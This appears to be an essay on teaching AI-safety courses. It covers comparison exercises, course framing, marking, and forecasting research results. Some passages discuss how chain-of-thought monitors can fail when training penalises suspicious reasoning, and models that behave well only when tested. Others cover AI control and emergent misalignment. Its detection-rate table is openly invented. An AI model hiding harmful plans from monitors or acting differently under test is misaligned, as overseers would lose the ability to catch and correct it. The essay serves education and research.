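*A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) describes an older experiment in which adults had to learn names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Some first spent 12 minutes copying the letters one after another, while others spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other letter. The copiers then learnt the names no faster than people who had never seen the letters, but those who had contrasted them learnt significantly faster. They had noticed the features that distinguish the letters, such as the length of a stroke, which people can copy without realising that they matter.

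Comparison also helps people see what two cases have in common. Once they have lined up the matching parts, they can ignore details that belong to only one case and more easily spot the important differences, because these occur in corresponding parts of both.

Chain-of-thought monitoring and interpretability probes both aim to catch a model that is planning something harmful before it acts. A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for signs of such a plan in the network's internal activity. Both agendas need the plan to leave a sign, a method that detects it, and a person who acts on the warning. But monitoring assumes that the written reasoning reflects the plan, while the probe assumes that the plan leaves a recognisable pattern inside the network.

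A participant who studies monitoring alone may write that it "assumes we can tell what the model is thinking". That is true of both agendas, so it can't help her choose between them. When she compares the two, she has to be more exact. A designer can make the difference easier to find by adding results, which are invented here.

| How developers trained the model | Harmful plans caught by reading its reasoning | Harmful plans caught by the probe |
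|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 70% |
| Extra training that penalises suspicious-looking reasoning | 40% | 65% |

Participants first say what both methods need to work, then explain why the extra training hurts one so much more than the other. Finally, they predict what would happen with a model that writes out no reasoning. A monitor would have nothing to read, but the probe might still work. A facilitator can mark these answers fairly reliably, but not answers about which agenda a funder should back, because that depends on many things, including how developers will train future models.

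### How much comparison helps

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013), the main summary of this research, combined 336 tests from 57 experiments, about 40 of which lasted less than an hour. On average, people who compared cases did better than people in other conditions by 0.50 standard deviations, but some of the others had studied only one case or none. The fairest comparison is with people who studied the same cases one after the other. Compared with them, the advantage was 0.37 standard deviations.

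The advantage also depended on when people took the test, at 0.57 on immediate tests and 0.22 on tests on a later day. Participants in an alignment course may not choose a research direction until months afterwards, so the smaller figure is more relevant, and it may still be too high.

Alfieri and colleagues found a large difference between tasks:

| What learners looked for | Average effect | Tests |
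|---|---|---|
| Similarities only | 0.68 | 198 |
| Similarities and differences | 0.28 | 131 |
| Differences only | −0.19 | 7 |

Participants should look for differences between two agendas as well as for what they share, because the critical assumption is usually one of the differences. Most of these studies, by contrast, used two examples of a single idea. In one well-known pair of stories, a general splits his army to attack from several directions and a fire chief has water thrown from all sides at once. Learners had to see that the solution was the same, so the differences between armies and fires could only distract them. Alfieri and colleagues point out that few studies contrasted different concepts or procedures, and that most of the tests didn't require learners to tell them apart. The negative result for differences comes from one experiment, discussed below.

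They suggest that teachers who do want to bring out a contrast start with similarities. A biology class could work out why a cactus and a yeast are both eukaryotes before asking why one is a plant and the other a fungus. With alignment agendas, participants would mark the steps that two theories of change share before asking where they differ. Participants who work in this order should find the critical assumption more often than those who simply list differences, since a list can fill up with irrelevant facts, such as which field is older.

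The research on negotiation is closer to a course's aims, because negotiators have to recognise for themselves when an idea applies. One strategy that trainees learn is the contingent contract. If a seller is sure that a machine will last five years and the buyer doubts it, they can agree on a partial refund if it fails sooner. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003) had some teams compare two training cases and identify the principle behind them, while others analysed the same cases separately. The teams that compared the cases were more likely to use the strategy in a new face-to-face negotiation than those that analysed them separately, which did no better than teams with no training.

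Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) likewise found in *Learning and Transfer* that comparing two cases had a marked advantage over studying them separately. In another of their experiments, people who got more help with the comparison used the strategy more often in a live negotiation. But Alfieri and colleagues put the average effect for that experiment at only 0.07, so the benefit may have depended on the measure or on how much help people received.

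These results suggest that a course can't rely on participants to compare agendas by themselves. Participants who summarise interpretability in week 3 and scalable oversight in week 4 have done something like analysing two cases separately, however good their summaries are. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) say that comparing analogous examples is the best-established way to get people to apply an idea to new cases, and that the evidence for alternatives, such as explaining an example to oneself, is inconsistent. Gentner is an author of 26 of the 57 experiments in the meta-analysis, so she isn't a neutral judge, but other researchers have also found that comparison has an advantage.

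In the negotiation studies, experimenters could measure success by counting who used the strategy they had taught, and that strategy, the contingent contract, is a good idea when two parties disagree about the future. Comparing agendas could just as easily teach a false general lesson. If a course happens to pick two agendas that both depend on developers heeding a warning, participants may conclude that all alignment research does, and there is no answer key they can check this against.

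### Whether to compare before or after the reading

Most courses assign readings first and exercises afterwards. Schwartz and Bransford tested nearly the reverse order with 24 undergraduates, 21 of whom took the final tests. The material covered eight findings about memory. One was that people who read a story tend to remember the obstacles to a character's goal.

The students received simplified results from two sets of classic experiments. Each student analysed one set by graphing whatever patterns seemed important, and read a summary of the other set with the patterns already pointed out. Five days later, they heard the same one-hour lecture on all eight findings. A week after the lecture, they predicted the results of an unfamiliar experiment, in which people read an obscure passage about washing clothes either with or without its title.

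The students based clearly more predictions on findings whose data they had analysed than on findings they had only read about before the lecture. Each student did both, so differences in ability can't explain this. But they averaged 93% on a true-false test of the same findings, with little difference between the two sets.

This result is especially useful for telling evaluation from rehearsal. The students recognised all the findings, but those they had worked out from data were more likely to occur to them when needed. A quiz that asks participants to pick monitoring's critical assumption from four options would probably not detect such a difference.

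Analysis didn't work well without the lecture. Across the three experiments, students who analysed the cases and then heard the lecture made more accurate predictions than students who analysed them twice without a lecture. They also did better than students who summarised a relevant text before the lecture. In the first experiment, though, drawing graphs probably took longer than reading a summary, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit.

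*Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar pattern in school physics. In the first study, of 128 adolescents, one group learnt formulas such as the one for density and then practised on a set of cases. Another group had to invent a formula from the same cases before learning the standard one. Both groups did equally well on ordinary word problems, but the inventors were better at applying the idea of a ratio to other topics.

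In the meta-analysis, the average effect was 1.18 when learners got the general principle after comparing cases and 0.37 when they got it before. Alfieri and colleagues say that the larger figure rests on three experiments, all of them Schwartz and Bransford's, so it isn't independent confirmation that giving the principle afterwards works better.

A course could easily try this by handing out the table of detection rates 20 minutes before the readings on monitoring and probes. If the research findings apply here, participants will do about as well as before on a factual quiz but better at predicting where a new method will fail.

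Schwartz and Bransford's lecturer explained well-established findings, but a lecturer on alignment agendas may also pass on a contested opinion about which is best. Participants who have just done the preparation may absorb that opinion more deeply too, even if it is wrong. So it would be sensible for the facilitator to explain in the lecture how the methods work and what experiments have found, and to withhold her own ranking until participants have written theirs.

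### When participants know neither agenda

The main limit on this comes from a study of algebra lessons. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2009), in *The Importance of Prior Knowledge When Comparing Examples*, studied 236 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils. Some compared two methods of solving the same equation, some compared different types of equation solved by the same method, and the rest studied the examples one at a time.

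A pupil can solve 3(*x* + 1) = 15 by multiplying out the bracket to get 3*x* + 3 = 15, or by dividing both sides by 3 to get *x* + 1 = 5. Pupils who compared methods had to say how the two differed and what kind of equation makes one easier. Dividing first is quicker here because 15 is a multiple of 3, but it would produce a fraction if the right-hand side were 16.

Pupils who had tried to use algebra on a test beforehand learnt more from comparing methods. Those who hadn't were better off studying examples one at a time or comparing types of equation. The experiment's average effect in the meta-analysis is −0.10, but such an average can combine a benefit for one group with a loss for another.

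Alfieri and colleagues found no sign that experience mattered across their whole sample. But they classified learners roughly, as having little, some or extensive experience, and most of the studies used two examples of one idea. A beginner who compares two methods has to learn both while comparing them. Two agendas are much more like two methods, so the algebra study is probably the better guide, though it is only one experiment.

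A participant who first reads about monitoring and probes on Monday and has to compare them on Thursday is still working out what a probe is while keeping two unfamiliar chains of reasoning in her head. She may well compare whatever is easiest, such as how confident the researchers sound. Going by the algebra result, she would learn more by writing out one agenda's theory of change in the first week and comparing it with a rival in the second. BlueDot's pair-teaching activity did part of this in 2024, since each partner had researched one approach before hearing about the other.

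A course that repeats the 90-minute session every week could also keep one agenda from the week before, so that participants argue about A and B, then B and C. But participants may then judge each new agenda by the standards of the familiar one. Someone who started with interpretability, for example, may fault every rival for not showing what happens inside the network. Half of the cohort could start from a different agenda to show whether the starting point affects participants' judgments.

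Beginners can sometimes learn by comparing from the start. In *Developing Procedural Flexibility* (2012), the same three researchers taught 198 eighth graders who had not been taught multi-step equations. Pupils who compared methods straight away chose and switched between methods more flexibly than pupils who were shown the second method later, and were still ahead a month afterwards. The lessons took about three hours, which may be part of the reason. If a course has to introduce both agendas in one week, it should give participants more time for the comparison or shorten the two accounts.

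The algebra task also suggests asking participants what would have to be true of future AI systems for monitoring to catch more harmful plans than probes do, which is a better question than which agenda is best. Two people who disagree about what those systems will be like can still agree on the answer, and a marker can assess their reasons. Participants can at best look for evidence from current models, whereas pupils can solve an equation both ways and see which solution is shorter.

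### Critical thinking and knowledge of the subject

Course designers may hope that comparing agendas will make participants better critical thinkers in general. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis and the largest relevant summary, combined 341 effects from experiments and quasi-experiments that used standardised tests. Teaching improved critical thinking by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all seemed to help. An agenda exercise in a cohort includes discussion and realistic problems, and it can include mentoring if the facilitator gives individual advice.

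In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, Huber and Kuncel (2016) estimated that students' critical thinking improves by about 0.59 standard deviations over their whole time at college, so a few weeks of exercises should produce a small improvement at most. Standardised tests of critical thinking also tend to supply the necessary information and have an answer key. Someone could get better at them and still be unable to judge whether a probe would work on a model much larger than today's.

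The psychologist Daniel Willingham explains why this might happen in *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* (2007). In his view, people can't separate the process of thinking from what they are thinking about. They tend to notice a new problem's surface details, such as the army or the fire, and miss the structure it shares with problems they have solved. Knowing the subject well makes that structure easier to see. General advice has limited value without such knowledge, because a student may learn that she should consider an issue from several sides but not know enough to say what the other sides are.

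Any participant can remember the instruction to find an agenda's critical assumption, but following it takes knowledge of the subject. For example, to see that monitoring could fail if developers penalise suspicious-looking reasoning, a participant has to know something about how developers train models.

There is evidence that general methods can carry over to new problems. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) gave people brief training in the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and found that they reasoned better about everyday problems, including kinds the training hadn't covered. Willingham doesn't deny that people can learn useful strategies, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a strategy helps people who lack the relevant facts.

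Comparing agendas probably teaches participants a good question to ask about a new agenda, but not the facts they need to answer it. A participant who has learnt to ask what would happen if nobody did the research can ask it about Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI. To answer, she has to know what neuroscientists and AI companies are likely to do anyway. If she answers badly, she may have learnt to evaluate agendas but not know enough neuroscience. A course that wants to see how she judges an unfamiliar agenda should therefore give her the relevant facts along with it.

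## When answers repeat the course's own framing

Most assignments ask about agendas that the course has just taught, so participants get much more from the readings than facts. A course can supply four things that go into a comparison:

- the *agendas* on offer
- the *categories* that group them
- the *criteria* for comparing them
- the *arguments* for and against each one

If a course supplies all four, a participant can write a confident comparison without making a judgement of her own.

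### One answer and where it came from

Suppose the assignment is to say whether alignment or control deserves more effort over the next three years. Here is a made-up answer from someone who took BlueDot's AGI Strategy course in spring 2026:

> I'd put more effort into control. I don't trust anyone to solve alignment in three years, and control still protects us if they fail. It is probably easier to achieve, and a well-controlled model could help with the remaining safety research. I accept that control won't contain a superintelligence, and that a careless company could skip it. But we don't have permanent protection, so I'd take temporary protection that works and use the time it gives us to get alignment right.

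The course supplied both agendas, though the answer looks like independent thought because the writer takes a side and admits its weaknesses. Both agendas are among the course's few required readings on constraining AI. BlueDot Impact's *Layer 2*, a page from that version of the course, lists interpretability, evaluations and data filtering as optional.

The categories also came from the course, which sorted solutions into three layers: preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous capabilities and withstanding dangerous actions. Alignment and control are both in the second layer, so they look like alternative ways to do the same job. An international treaty is in the first. A treaty that slowed AI development would also provide more time, but the writer never compares it with control.

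*A Playbook for Securing AI* (2026), an essay by someone taking a BlueDot course with the same three layers, records the criteria and arguments that one participant learnt. According to the essay, the course gave three reasons to want control: it may be easier to achieve than alignment, controlled models could help with safety work, and they could demonstrate what unsafe behaviour looks like. The essay also gives two limits: other companies may not adopt control, and it doesn't scale to superintelligence. The made-up answer uses two of the three reasons and both limits. It judges control by how easy it is, how far it scales and how much time it gains, and all three criteria are also in the essay.

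The writer's doubt that anyone will solve alignment in three years may be her own contribution. A facilitator could ask her why she believes that, and a good reply would be evidence of evaluation. Unlike someone who copies a published summary, she may not have been dishonest. She may have absorbed the course's account so thoroughly that she no longer remembers which parts of her answer came from it.

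### Evidence that this happens

The real essay contains a more striking example. Its author describes three camps on how to withstand dangerous AI. One wants governments to control AGI, another would hand control to an aligned superintelligence, and the third wants to build defences and spread access to AI widely. The author chooses the third. The list comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who also advocates the third option. His essay "d/acc: one year later" is the only required reading in BlueDot Impact's *Layer 3*, so the required reading in that layer gave the author no other list to choose from.

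The author credits Buterin openly and may well be right. The author, who grew up in Nigeria, also adds an original argument that local computing and production matter a great deal in Lagos, because people there could otherwise depend on a single foreign cloud provider. A marker who looked only at the conclusion would miss this reason to judge solutions partly by who can use them.

In Clifford's *Thread*, an online discussion among people who had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, one participant said they could now "situate new facts into existing taxonomies". This is a useful skill, but someone who files every unfamiliar agenda under a heading they already know also fits new facts into existing taxonomies. The same participant felt better able to tell when prominent people disagree, and wished the course had included more counter-arguments. Another had hoped for more on whether AI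 is an existential risk at all, and the course hadn't changed their mind much because it covered little of this.

Two readers of *Alignment research exercises*, Ngo's list of several dozen exercises for people who already know his course material, commented on how hard it is to get rid of a framing. One thought that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* might have done more harm than good by introducing distinctions that were then hard to set aside, such as the one between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The other worried about terms that people in the field take for granted, such as "objective" and "reward", and wrote that "deliberate unseeing is extremely hard". These are two reports from people who chose to comment online, and the first is about a book rather than a course, so they show that absorbed concepts can get in the way but not how often this happens.

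Yudkowsky's essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password* describes how students learn to give answers of this kind. A teacher asks why a metal plate next to a radiator feels warmer on the far side than on the near side. A student answers "heat conduction," a phrase she has heard in class. But conduction would normally make the near side warmer, so the phrase doesn't explain the difference. Yudkowsky calls it a password because the student chose it to satisfy the teacher and it doesn't lead her to expect any particular temperature.

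A participant can also repeat "control buys time" as a password. To turn it into a claim about the world, she has to say roughly how much time control gives, who would use it and for what. She could then say what would count against the claim, such as companies spending no more on alignment after adopting good control measures than they did before.

Jiménez-Aleixandre, Bugallo Rodríguez and Duschl (2000) found a similar pattern in *"Doing the lesson" or "doing science"*, for which they recorded ninth graders in Galicia, Spain, working in groups over six genetics classes. At some moments the pupils talked science, and at others they mainly acted the part of students, which the researchers call "doing the lesson". The pupils made many claims but justified fewer of them. This case study of one class of teenagers can't show how common the problem is among adults. But it suggests that markers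 should look at how a participant connects her evidence to her claim, since a claim alone is easy to pick up from a reading.

The best experimental evidence comes from research on *design fixation*, the tendency of designers to stick to an example they have seen. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* describes the original experiment, which Jansson and Smith published in 1991. Half of the participants saw a picture of an example design before they started, and the other half got only the problem. Those who had seen the example used its features more often than those who hadn't, and this happened with four different problems. Some of the features were deliberate flaws, and people repeated them even when told not to. Simply telling people on a course to think beyond its categories may therefore achieve little.

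Examples can help as well as harm. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to them and fewer categories of ideas, but their ideas were more novel. Designing an object is a very different task from judging research. If the finding does carry over to alignment courses, a framing may narrow the range of agendas participants think of while improving what they say about each one.

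### When the course changes its outline

BlueDot reorganised AGI Strategy during 2026, which raises the question of how long a course's framing stays useful. In the March outline, the unit on solutions is called "Defence in Depth" and goes through the three layers. BlueDot still used the layers in April, though it had moved a 20-minute item called "Building defences" from after them to before them. The layers also appear in a page stored in June. In the outline from late September, the unit on strategies has replaced "Defence in Depth", and it includes an item called "Pacing and alternative strategies" as well as the item on objections. The layers no longer appear in the titles, although they may still appear in the course text.

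The labels in a mapping from April are of little use by September. A participant who remembers that control "constrains" and that treaties "prevent" has learnt where a course once put them. It is more useful to know that control researchers may have a weaker, trusted model watch a stronger one, and that this probably won't work against a superintelligence. This knowledge remains relevant however a course arranges its units.

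Her conclusions are more fragile. In its 2025 plan for new courses, BlueDot Impact wrote that people shouldn't debate whether the layers are needed, only "how thick each one should be". This is reasonable, since any safeguard can fail, but it makes "some of everything" the natural answer to any question about priorities. It also discourages participants from asking whether layers are the right strategy. One very strong layer might be worth more than several weak ones against an adversary that can get past any weak defence.

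With a unit on pacing in the outline, slowing AI development and improving control become two ways of buying time, and the writer of the made-up answer would have to say why she prefers control. If she argues, for example, that a company can adopt control by itself while a slowdown needs many governments to agree, her preference doesn't depend on the old outline. It probably does if she can't give a reason. An instructor can make this an exercise with little preparation by giving participants both outlines and asking which of their conclusions would change.

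Categories can also be useful outside the course. *Stratified Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adapts BlueDot's three layers to the harm that AI could do to animals, for example by making factory farms more efficient. The author replaces "constrain" with "shape", because AI systems may need to gain a concern for animal welfare as well as lose dangerous abilities. The author adds field-building as a foundation and notes that alternative proteins belong partly in two layers. These changes took thought, but the post keeps BlueDot's conclusion that no layer should be neglected, and only briefly considers the case for putting everything into prevention.

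### Why newcomers need a framing

The best reply to these concerns is that nobody can criticise a framing before learning one. A beginner who doesn't know what a treaty or a control measure would do can't say whether they belong in the same category. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that people learn language by copying others, and that a teacher who offers an unexplained word may not have finished explaining it. In Clifford's discussion, a participant valued being able to misuse terms and be corrected, and said this led to a more coherent picture of the subject. On this view, repeating the course's framing is normal early on and a concern only if participants are still doing it at the end.

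Agreement with the course isn't proof of rehearsal either. If its arguments are good, people who evaluate them carefully will mostly agree with them.

Some courses also encourage participants to question the framing. In week 3 of his 2022 curriculum, Ngo pointed out that most of the readings so far had assumed the current paradigm of deep learning. He asked whether this was reasonable, and how far a future paradigm shift would undermine them. In week 6 he asked how the circuits hypothesis, a claim about how neural networks represent what they have learnt, might be false. He took the categories for weeks 4 and 5 from Christiano's talk on the alignment landscape, which participants had studied in week 3, so they could see whose categories they were using. BlueDot Impact described its five layers as only "one useful way of categorising" safety work.

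The reply is a convincing answer to anyone who wants a course with no framing. It is a weaker defence of how courses use questions like Ngo's, which were only discussion prompts and easy to skip. A beginner would also struggle to answer the week 3 question about deep learning, because the main readings on an agenda less tied to deep learning came in week 7.

### Signs of rehearsal

A marker can look for the following signs in ordinary submissions. Each could have an innocent explanation, so the marker should ask a follow-up question before drawing a conclusion.

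| Sign | Innocent explanation | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Every option comes from the required readings | They are the leading options | What else did you consider, and why did you reject it? |
| The reasons match a reading in number and order | The participant took good notes | Which reason could you drop without changing your mind? |
| Claims have no link to evidence | The word limit was tight | What would you expect to see if this were false? |
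| Everything fits neatly into one category | The categories are good | What belongs in two of them, or in none? |
| The answer admits weaknesses that never affect its conclusion | The weaknesses are minor | How serious would they have to be for you to switch? |
| Most of the cohort raises the same objection | It is the best objection | How would a supporter of the agenda reply? |

The fifth sign is a concession whose consequences the writer doesn't address, which is easy to mistake for balance. In the made-up answer, the writer accepts that control won't hold a superintelligence but doesn't say what she would do if one might arrive within three years. By her own account, control would then fail when people needed it most. If she has thought about this, she can say how likely she thinks such an early arrival is and why she still chooses control.

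### Repairs and their costs

Before the readings, participants get a short, neutral description of each agenda and spend ten minutes answering the question. They answer it again after the readings, and mark what they changed and why. The first answer serves as a baseline, like the group that saw no example in the design experiment, because it shows which categories and reasons participants would have used anyway. The drawbacks are that some beginners will have little to say, and that others may defend their first answer just because they wrote it down. People who have already read a lot about AI will also bring someone else's framing with them.

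*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides people into two camps. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies over binding safety standards, while Camp B opposes a race to superintelligence. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* rejects this framing as counterproductive and instead divides people by what they work on. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues.

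A good test case is an employee of a leading AI company who, according to the post about camps, would have signed a 2025 statement on superintelligence if he hadn't feared for his career. His views seem to put him in Camp B, but if his job is to make the company's models safer, his work belongs to Plan 2. Participants who try to place him will notice that people can oppose the race and still work on getting through it safely, which is easy to miss when the two camps are the only categories.

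In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) hypothesise that some examples restrict people's ideas while others stimulate them. A second taxonomy is probably more stimulating if it sorts by a new criterion than if it only adds categories. A course could also use Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, which includes dominance, in which the United States uses a technological lead to work on safety, and relinquishment as separate plans.

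The extra reading takes time, and participants may just memorise both schemes. Both schemes can also leave out the same view. For example, neither the camps nor the two plans have an obvious place for someone who worries mainly about terrorists using ordinary AI models. A commenter on *Alignment research exercises* suggested treating a framing as a kind of role-play, with a clearly marked start and finish. This takes almost no effort, since the facilitator only has to tell the group when to stop using the categories, but the commenter expected it to work only "somewhat".

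Another exercise asks participants to name an agenda that the course left out and say which danger it would reduce. They may find that the omission was reasonable, and explaining why also takes judgement. One reader of Ngo's exercise list, who had already spent some time working on interpretability, noticed unprompted that the list had no exercises on it and proposed one. The task favours people with such outside knowledge, and everyone else can get a name from a catalogue or a chatbot. Markers should therefore give credit only for the explanation, and they need to know enough about the field to judge an agenda they didn't expect.

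*Criteria chosen by participants.* Each person writes down two or three criteria before seeing the course's own. Someone with the Nigerian author's concerns might ask whether an agenda would protect people in countries that have no say over AI companies. Control looks worse by that standard if it depends entirely on foreign companies choosing to use it. Answers become harder to compare, however, because two participants may reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. People can also pick criteria that suit the agenda they already like. To limit this, a facilitator can collect the criteria before announcing the agendas, as with the weights in a mapping exercise. The facilitator can also have everyone apply one shared criterion, so that some answers remain comparable.

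Nobody seems to have tested any of these repairs in an alignment course. The early answer is the best repair to try first, because it takes only ten minutes and the facilitator can compare it with what participants write later.

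## Giving feedback and testing whether judgement improved

A facilitator who compares a participant's early and late answers can see what changed, but not whether the late answer is better. Nobody knows which alignment agendas will reduce risk the most, so she has no answer key to mark against. She could instead judge the answers by expert opinion, later events, or how well the participant reasoned.

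### When to trust intuition

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the cues a person notices to predict what follows, and that the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who forecast politics years ahead meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people without skill can feel as confident as people who have it.

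Choosing an agenda meets both conditions poorly. Someone who backs interpretability today may wait ten years to learn whether it prevented a disaster, and even then she won't see what would have happened without it. The cues change too, since a lesson about one generation of AI systems may not hold for the next. And most researchers choose an agenda only a few times in their careers, so they would have few cases to learn from even if the feedback were perfect.

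Smaller questions are more promising. A research team can find out within weeks whether one method of detecting deception beats another on a particular test. A course could collect dozens of such questions and give participants the answers straight away. This would be good practice if people can learn to predict the results of experiments, but the evidence on that is mixed, even for experts.

### How well experts predict research

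In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and removed the results. They then asked 25 experts in natural-language processing which idea in a pair had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Of these experts, 68% had published on the topic they judged. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and each expert spent about nine minutes per pair.

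The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Taking only the best-performing person on each topic raises this to 60%, but that overstates accuracy because those people were picked after the results were known. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, not far above the 69% or so expected if five people tossed coins. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also harder than most in the collection.

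More interesting for course designers, Wen and colleagues improved GPT-4.1's predictions by training it on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and letting it search earlier papers. Its accuracy on the full set of 1,585 test pairs rose from about 52% to 77%, and it scored 64.4% on the 45 pairs that the experts judged. So research outcomes do seem to contain regularities that can be learned, and the experts may have done badly because no researcher sees the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons. But Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the model relies on superficial features, and it got only 21 of 33 unpublished ideas right, which could be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also finds that training on past outcomes works, and that small trained models can match or beat the leading general ones, though it covers only language-processing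 research.

People's confidence may still be informative. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), experts were more likely to be right when they felt more confident. Wen and colleagues point out that their task was easier, because they only had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. But the finding is still a good reason to ask participants for probabilities and not just a yes or no.

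Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied how experts' ratings of research ideas change once somebody does the research. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the results. Other reviewers had already rated the same ideas as proposals. These are the average ratings out of 10.

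| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas were rated clearly higher than the human ideas on paper, but lost that lead once people tried them. Si and colleagues had too few projects to say whether the model's ideas ended up worse, but the ratings for those ideas did fall significantly more. For individual ideas, the ratings before and after the trial were mostly only weakly correlated.

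Someone who marks a written case for an agenda is in the same position as the reviewers who saw only proposals. She should therefore be modest about her judgement of which agenda is promising, and avoid giving students marks for agreeing with her.

### Marking against expert opinion

Experts' views on agendas are easy to find, but experts disagree too much for their views to serve as an answer key. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, got the most votes, six, but two people were against it. Black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside, and governance research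 got four votes each.

A participant could quote an expert in support of either of the two technical agendas. Evan Hubinger found it hard to imagine success without interpretability, because he thought nothing else could reliably rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra said researchers were making real progress on evaluations but had "no traction" on interpretability. She thought evaluations might provide up to 85% of what is needed. McLean also couldn't get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so agent foundations' low profile in his results isn't evidence against that agenda.

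A newer and larger survey has a different problem, which is that its scores for areas within interpretability vary widely. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate technical research areas on importance and tractability, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each area's score for promise is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" came 13th of the 76 areas with enough ratings, and the experts largely agreed about it. "Feature and circuit analysis", another area of interpretability, came 60th. The experts disagreed more about only one other area, and their ratings of its importance had a standard deviation of 1.7 on a five-point scale. If a participant writes that interpretability is promising, a marker could use this survey to mark her right or wrong, depending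 on which of these two areas the marker checks.

Also, only seven or eight people rated the importance of each of these two areas, and only three rated that of the area that came first overall. Experts mostly rated areas they worked in. The survey's questions were about harms of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion, and about what $10 million could achieve in two years, so a participant thinking about human extinction, or about a theory that needs 15 years, is answering a different question.

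AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally doubt that current agendas cover the plausible approaches well, or that current work is on track to solve alignment.

I think the best objection to an expert key is that it would teach participants to defer. Four of McLean's interviewees complained that people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves, and one, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many are "deferring when they don't even realize" it. A facilitator can make better use of the surveys by waiting until participants have committed to an answer, then showing them two experts who disagree and asking what the disagreement depends on. For Hubinger and Cotra, a good answer would be that it depends on whether behavioural tests can catch a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

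### A case with the ending removed

Later results make a better answer key, as long as participants don't know them yet. Participants read only what researchers knew on a certain date, write down predictions, and then find out what happened. Research on sparse autoencoders suits this exercise well, with early March 2025 as the cutoff date.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so people learn little by reading neurons one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally, each feature has one meaning. Let **x** be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the model, and **x̂** the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild it from the features. In the standard version, training minimises

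‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

The first part of the formula penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A careful participant can notice, before seeing any results, that nothing in the formula rewards features that help with safety, or even features that people can understand.

The reading pack should make the hopes of the time understandable. In 2024, Anthropic had extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model brought the bridge into almost everything. The pack should also cover known weaknesses, such as the information lost in rebuilding, and a finding from February 2025 that models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in quite unrelated conversations. Participants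 then give a probability for each of these outcomes:

- A team trains classifiers to recognise harmful requests and tests them on kinds of harmful request that they haven't seen. A classifier that uses sparse-autoencoder features beats an ordinary probe on the model's raw activity.
- Researchers study a model that became broadly malicious after narrow training. With sparse autoencoders, they find a feature that they can turn up or down to cause or suppress the bad behaviour.

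The classifier result came later that month and was negative. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the ordinary probes did better, and that their team was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The positive result on malicious behaviour came in June 2025, when Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI described a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled it. Facilitators can find both papers in Arb Research's 2025 review.

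Using both results is important. If the case contained only DeepMind's, participants might just learn to bet against popular methods.

The facilitator can score each prediction by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is called a Brier score, and lower is better. If the sparse-autoencoder classifier loses, someone who gave it an 80% chance of winning scores 0.64, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.09. A prediction of 50% always scores 0.25.

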